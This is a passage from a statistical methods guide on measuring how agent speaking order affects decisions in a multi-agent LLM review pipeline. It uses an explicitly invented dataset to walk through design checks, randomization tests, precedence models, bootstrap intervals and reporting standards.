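An invented data set from the reviewer pipeline illustrates the analysis. Before the experiment, the company sorted 240 requests into 120 routine and 120 contested ones and settled the correct decision for each. It then ran every request once under each of 12 orders, in a random sequence and with a full reset before each run. As a same-order control, it ran each request once more under one of those orders, repeating each order on 20 requests. At $1.68 a run, the 3,120 runs cost about $5,200.

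The company also wrote down in advance that it would test whether putting A (security) before C (cost) changes the share of correct decisions, and whether the effect differs between routine and contested requests. It had reason to expect a difference, because including A's audit in C's price is sensible for a risky tool but can make a harmless one look too expensive.

### Checking the orders and the runs

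The 12 orders come from three differently labelled Williams squares, and the company wants to fit the pairwise-order model, which has one precedence effect for each of the six pairs of agents. Each square contains two orders and their reverses, so the 12 orders form six reversed pairs. The evaluator takes one order from each reversed pair and writes it as a row of six numbers, +1 or −1, showing which agent comes first in each pair of agents. Georgiou and colleagues show that the evaluator can estimate all six effects only if no row is a linear combination of the others. These 12 orders meet this condition, as does any other choice of three different squares.

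An effect can be estimable but imprecise. With these orders, the estimate for A before C is the average of only two differences, BDAC minus CADB and ACDB minus BDCA, because the other five effects cancel. If all results are equally noisy, the standard error of this estimate is about 1.3 times as large as with the balanced subset of 12 orders, and for three of the other pairs (A and B, A and D, B and D) it is about 1.8 times as large. It is better to check this before paying for the runs.

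The next check is for missing results. Of the 2,880 main runs, 41 had no usable decision. A server timed out in 29, which were spread evenly over the orders, and the company repeated these from the saved starting state. In the other 12, the decider gave a conditional answer such as "approve if the audit passes". Nine of those came from the three orders in which A comments last, although only about three would be expected by chance. Dropping such runs would remove difficult requests from those orders, so the company followed the rule in its plan and counted them as incorrect. Counting all nine as correct would raise the average for those three orders by 1.3 percentage points.

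Xu and colleagues used a similar rule and counted any debate without a majority answer as wrong. This had little effect because 99.9% of debates reached a majority. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government AI bodies), advises evaluators to read the transcripts of failed and odd runs. Average scores can hide misread instructions, formatting errors and refusals.

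With the missing results settled, the company can tabulate or plot the number of correct decisions.

| Order | Routine (of 120) | Contested (of 120) | All (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 102 | 91 | 193 |
| ABDC | 99 | 87 | 186 |
| ACDB | 101 | 88 | 189 |
| BDAC | 98 | 86 | 184 |
| DABC | 99 | 86 | 185 |
| DACB | 101 | 90 | 191 |
| **Mean, A before C** | **100** | **88** | **188** |
| BCAD | 113 | 76 | 189 |
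| BDCA | 111 | 73 | 184 |
| CADB | 114 | 76 | 190 |
| CBAD | 113 | 75 | 188 |
| CDBA | 110 | 72 | 182 |
| DCBA | 111 | 72 | 183 |
| **Mean, C before A** | **112** | **74** | **186** |

A plot of only the last column would show almost no effect of order. The best order scores 80.4% and the worst 75.8%, a gap of 4.6 points, but this pipeline's run-to-run variation alone would produce a gap of about 3.6. The other two columns show clear differences in opposite directions.

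Grouping the same results by A's slot shows the pattern too.

| A's slot | Routine | Contested | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.9% | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| 2 | 87.2% | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| 3 | 90.0% | 65.8% | 77.9% |
| 4 | 92.2% | 60.3% | 76.3% |

The individual orders suggest that this apparent slot effect is due to precedence. A is in slot 2 in CADB, DABC and DACB. On routine requests, the pipeline got 114 right with CADB, a similar score to the other orders with cost first, but 99 with DABC and 101 with DACB. The three orders with A in slot 3 split in the same way.

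### Does order matter at all?

The mean score over the 12 orders is 77.9%. Two runs of a request gave different decisions 10.6% of the time under different orders and 5.8% of the time (14 of 240) under the same order. The difference is 4.8 percentage points, so order changes decisions even though the average score barely moves. On 32% of requests, at least one of the 12 decisions differed from the others. That figure has no matching control here, because a control using Paruchuri and colleagues' method would require 12 runs of one order.

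A randomization test shows whether differences between orders are larger than chance would produce, without assuming any particular statistical model:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the variance among the 12 order averages.
2. For each request, shuffle its 12 results among the 12 order labels.
3. Recalculate the statistic, and repeat the shuffle 10,000 times.
4. Count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as the real one.

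Shuffling within each request keeps its difficulty the same, whereas shuffling across requests would mix easy and hard ones, adding noise that hides real effects.

For all 240 requests together, about 48% of shuffles produce at least as much variance as the real data, so the test detects no effect. For routine and contested requests separately, none of the 10,000 shuffles produces that much, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001 for each. The test has to use a statistic that can detect the effect in question, and the variance among overall averages can't detect effects that cancel out.

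The test assumes that a request's 12 runs would be interchangeable if order had no effect. Drift or carryover between runs would break this assumption. The evaluator can look for such problems by plotting the share of correct decisions against the time of the run. If the runs took place in time blocks, the evaluator should also keep the shuffling within each block. A small p-value then indicates that order matters for at least some requests, but it does not measure how much.

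### Estimating the precedence effects

To estimate the effects, the company fits a logistic model with a separate effect for each request:

log-odds of a correct decision = type of request + request effect + sum over six pairs of (precedence parameter × z) + extra A–C parameter × z × (1 if contested, 0 if routine)

The z terms are the same as in the pairwise-order model. The request effect is a random effect, meaning the model treats the 240 levels of difficulty as draws from a bell curve. It accounts for the similarity among the 12 runs of one request.

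The company can convert the logistic model's results to percentage points by predicting the outcome of every request under both arrangements and comparing the averages. The table uses a simpler method that anyone can check, fitting the six effects directly to the 12 rates by least squares. The two methods should give similar estimates.

| Precedence effect | Routine | Contested | All |
|---|---|---|---|
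| A before C (planned) | −10.8 | +10.4 | −0.2 |
| A before B | +2.1 | +3.3 | +2.7 |
| A before D | 0.0 | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| B before C | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.0 |
| B before D | +1.3 | +2.9 | +2.1 |
| C before D | +0.8 | +1.7 | +1.3 |

The same A–C effects look very large on the log-odds scale. Putting A first multiplies the odds of a correct decision by roughly 0.07 for a routine request and 15 for a contested one. Most requests get the same decision almost every time, so even a large change in their odds hardly changes the decisions they get. As with the acceptance rates of research proposals, the two scales suit different questions, and a company that wants to know how many decisions will be right needs the percentages.

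The model assumes that A's place shifts the log-odds equally for all requests of one type. In these data, however, 33 of the 240 requests account for nearly all the shift, which the evaluator can see by calculating the A–C difference for each request. Adding a random slope corrects this by letting the effect of order vary between requests. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding one where a condition varies within items, unless the software then fails to find a stable solution.

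The precedence terms are harder to check. Under the pairwise-order model, every pair made up of an order and its reverse should have the same average. Here the averages range from 76.7% to 79.2%, and a spread at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. This check could reveal a penalty for two agents who comment next to each other, but not a slot effect that changes sign when the order is reversed. Six reversed pairs are just enough to estimate the model's six precedence effects, so the model will fit the differences within those pairs perfectly. That is why the comparison of CADB with DABC and DACB is useful.

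According to NIST, a well-specified model of this kind estimates accuracy across similar questions more precisely than simple averages do, but it requires more assumptions. Its estimates of difficulty can also help identify faulty tasks. If the pipeline gets an apparently simple request wrong in all 12 orders, the company should check whether its recorded answer is right.

### Intervals that respect the tasks

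The company calculates its intervals by resampling whole requests. It draws 120 routine and 120 contested requests at random, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each request drawn, it includes all 12 results and the control run. It then recalculates every figure. The company repeats the draw and the recalculation several thousand times, and the interval for each figure is the range that contains the middle 95% of its values.

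| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over orders | 77.9% | 74% to 82% |
| Excess disagreement | 4.8 points | 1.5 to 8.1 |
| A before C, routine | −10.8 points | −16 to −5 |
| A before C, contested | +10.4 points | 4 to 16 |
| A before C, all | −0.2 points | −4 to 4 |

If the company resampled the 2,880 runs individually, the interval for the mean would be 76.4% to 79.4%, less than half as wide as it should be.

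Resampling by request assumes that the requests are independent, so any that share a template should enter or leave the sample together. An evaluator can detect dependence by checking whether requests from the same source succeed and fail together. Resampling may not be the best choice for naturally grouped prompts. *A validity-guided workflow* cites simulations by Jackson (2020) in which standard errors corrected for grouping led to more accurate conclusions.

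### When an average hides the effect

An interaction means that the effect of order depends on something else, such as the type of request. The overall effect of putting A before C is almost zero here only because the test set contains equal numbers of routine and contested requests. If 80% of the company's real requests are routine, putting cost first would raise the share of correct decisions by about 6.6 points. An evaluator who reported only the overall figure would have told the company that the order of A and C doesn't matter.

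Order may also affect only borderline cases. In Temkit's study of judges that read earlier verdicts, a history full of "yes" verdicts, compared with a neutral one, shifted the bias score by 0.200 on ambiguous items but by only 0.004 on clearly negative ones.

In a model with an interaction, the main effect of one variable applies only where the other variable is zero. Xu and colleagues modelled how a strong agent's advantage from speaking first depends on the ability gap between the models. They set zero at the average gap, about 21 points, and estimated an advantage of 21.0 points there. If they had set zero at equal ability, the same equation would have given about 29 points, but they never tested teams of equally capable models.

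A common mistake is to test each group separately and compare which effects are significant. Suppose the order effect is 6 points in version 1 of a pipeline and 4 points in version 2, each with a standard error of 2.8. The first is significant and the second isn't. But the difference between them is 2 points with a standard error of 4, so there is no good evidence that the order effect differs between versions. The evaluator has to test that difference (the interaction) directly, ideally by running both versions on the same tasks.

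### Planned and exploratory results

The company planned in advance to examine the effect of placing A before C, so it can take those intervals at face value. The other five effects are exploratory. They give ten estimates across two types of request, and if these were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The largest of the five effects, A before B, is 2.7 points over all requests, with an interval of −0.4 to 5.8. It might be worth testing on new requests, but it isn't a reason to change the pipeline.

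Choices made after seeing the results can badly distort the conclusions. Messing cites a re-evaluation by Baumann and colleagues (2025) of research that used language models to label data. It found that someone free to choose the model and prompt afterwards could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects. In an agent pipeline, the evaluator can also choose the order of the agents.

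The plan should also specify the direction of each test. Xu and colleagues tested only whether accuracy improved. When they instructed the strong agent to be more agreeable, the team's accuracy fell by 5.1 points, and the test gave a p-value of 1.0. That value is correct for a test of improvement, but someone skimming the p-values could easily miss a substantial loss.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice to agree on the approach before collecting data. It also wants evaluators to keep the tasks they experiment with separate from those they use for the final result, and suggests reserving 20% to 30% of tasks for the final result as a starting point. This is probably too few for an order experiment, since a quarter of 240 requests is 60, which is enough to confirm only a very large effect.

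### Choosing a remedy

The company could fix an order and disclose it, which adds nothing to the cost of a run. Cost first is the better choice if most requests are routine, but the pipeline would be right on only about 62% of contested ones, and the choice could become wrong if the mix of requests changed. The company could instead use cost first for routine requests and security first for contested ones. In the test data, the pipeline would then be right 83.3% of the time, 5.4 percentage points above the mean over all orders. This requires sorting the requests before the reviewers see them, and sorting errors would reduce the gain.

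Averaging over a balanced set means running each request under all four orders of a Williams square and taking the majority decision, which raises the cost from $1.68 to $6.72 per request. It works poorly here because A comes before C in exactly two of the four orders, so a request whose outcome depends on whether A comes before C will usually split 2 to 2. In the example, this happens on about 10% of requests. The vote can't settle these ties, but they are useful if a person can decide them.

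Paruchuri and colleagues found similarly modest gains from voting with two Gemini models. Single runs averaged 62.9% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for a majority vote over three orders and 64.0% for a majority vote over six. Running two orders and answering only when they agreed also gave 64.8%, with two runs per task instead of three. However, that figure covers only the 80% of tasks that got an answer, and the rest are probably harder.

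Letting the reviewers comment independently removes the effect of speaking order. It needs no extra runs and is faster, because the reviewers can work at the same time. But C would never see A's request for an audit, so the pipeline would probably perform much as it does with cost first, well on routine requests and badly on contested ones. The order in which the decider reads the comments would still need its own test.

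Redesigning the handover would address the cause. C could always comment after A and give two prices, one for the request as submitted and one with A's conditions, and A could state whether each condition is required or only advisable. The decider would then know the price of the audit without mistaking it for part of the tool's price. This would require new instructions, slightly longer comments, and a new experiment on new requests. The main risk is that the new instructions create a different problem.

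When Xu and colleagues made the weak agents more accommodating, as well as instructing the strong agent to resist the others, the strong agent's influence rose from 68.4% to 71.4%, but the team's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. The company should therefore judge a new handover by correct decisions, not by whether the order effect has disappeared.

Given these data, the redesign is the best option to try first, and choosing the order by type of request can serve as a stopgap. If order had changed decisions without an identifiable cause, there would be nothing specific to redesign, and it would make more sense to use one fixed order and disclose it, or to send ties to a person.

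### What a report must state

Few readers get enough information to judge order sensitivity. Paruchuri and colleagues checked model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, and found none that reported a flip rate across orders. They propose reporting one next to accuracy. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), notes that disclosure norms differ between developers, outside evaluators, governments and academics.

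The same model can perform differently at two providers, so the International Network asks evaluators in its guide to record the provider as well as the version. *BayesJudge* proves that if a judge has to pick a winner, its verdicts can't show how often it would have called a tie, so a reader needs to know whether ties were possible. The table lists what a report on order effects should contain, with entries for the example.

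| State | In the example |
|---|---|
| What changed places | The four reviewers, who wrote new comments in every run; the decider always came last |
| Which orders, and why | The 12 orders listed above, from three Williams squares |
| How the evaluator assigned them | Every request under every order, in a random sequence |
| Resets | A new environment from a saved copy before each run |
| Repeats and control | One run per request and order, plus one repeat per request; 5.8% of repeats changed |
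| Rule for ties and missing results | 12 conditional approvals counted as incorrect; 29 timeouts repeated |
| Models and settings | Version, provider, temperature, reasoning setting and dates for all five agents |
| Results with intervals | Mean 77.9% (74% to 82%); excess disagreement 4.8 points (1.5 to 8.1); whole requests resampled |
| Planned and exploratory contrasts | A before C, by type of request, planned; the other five pairs exploratory |
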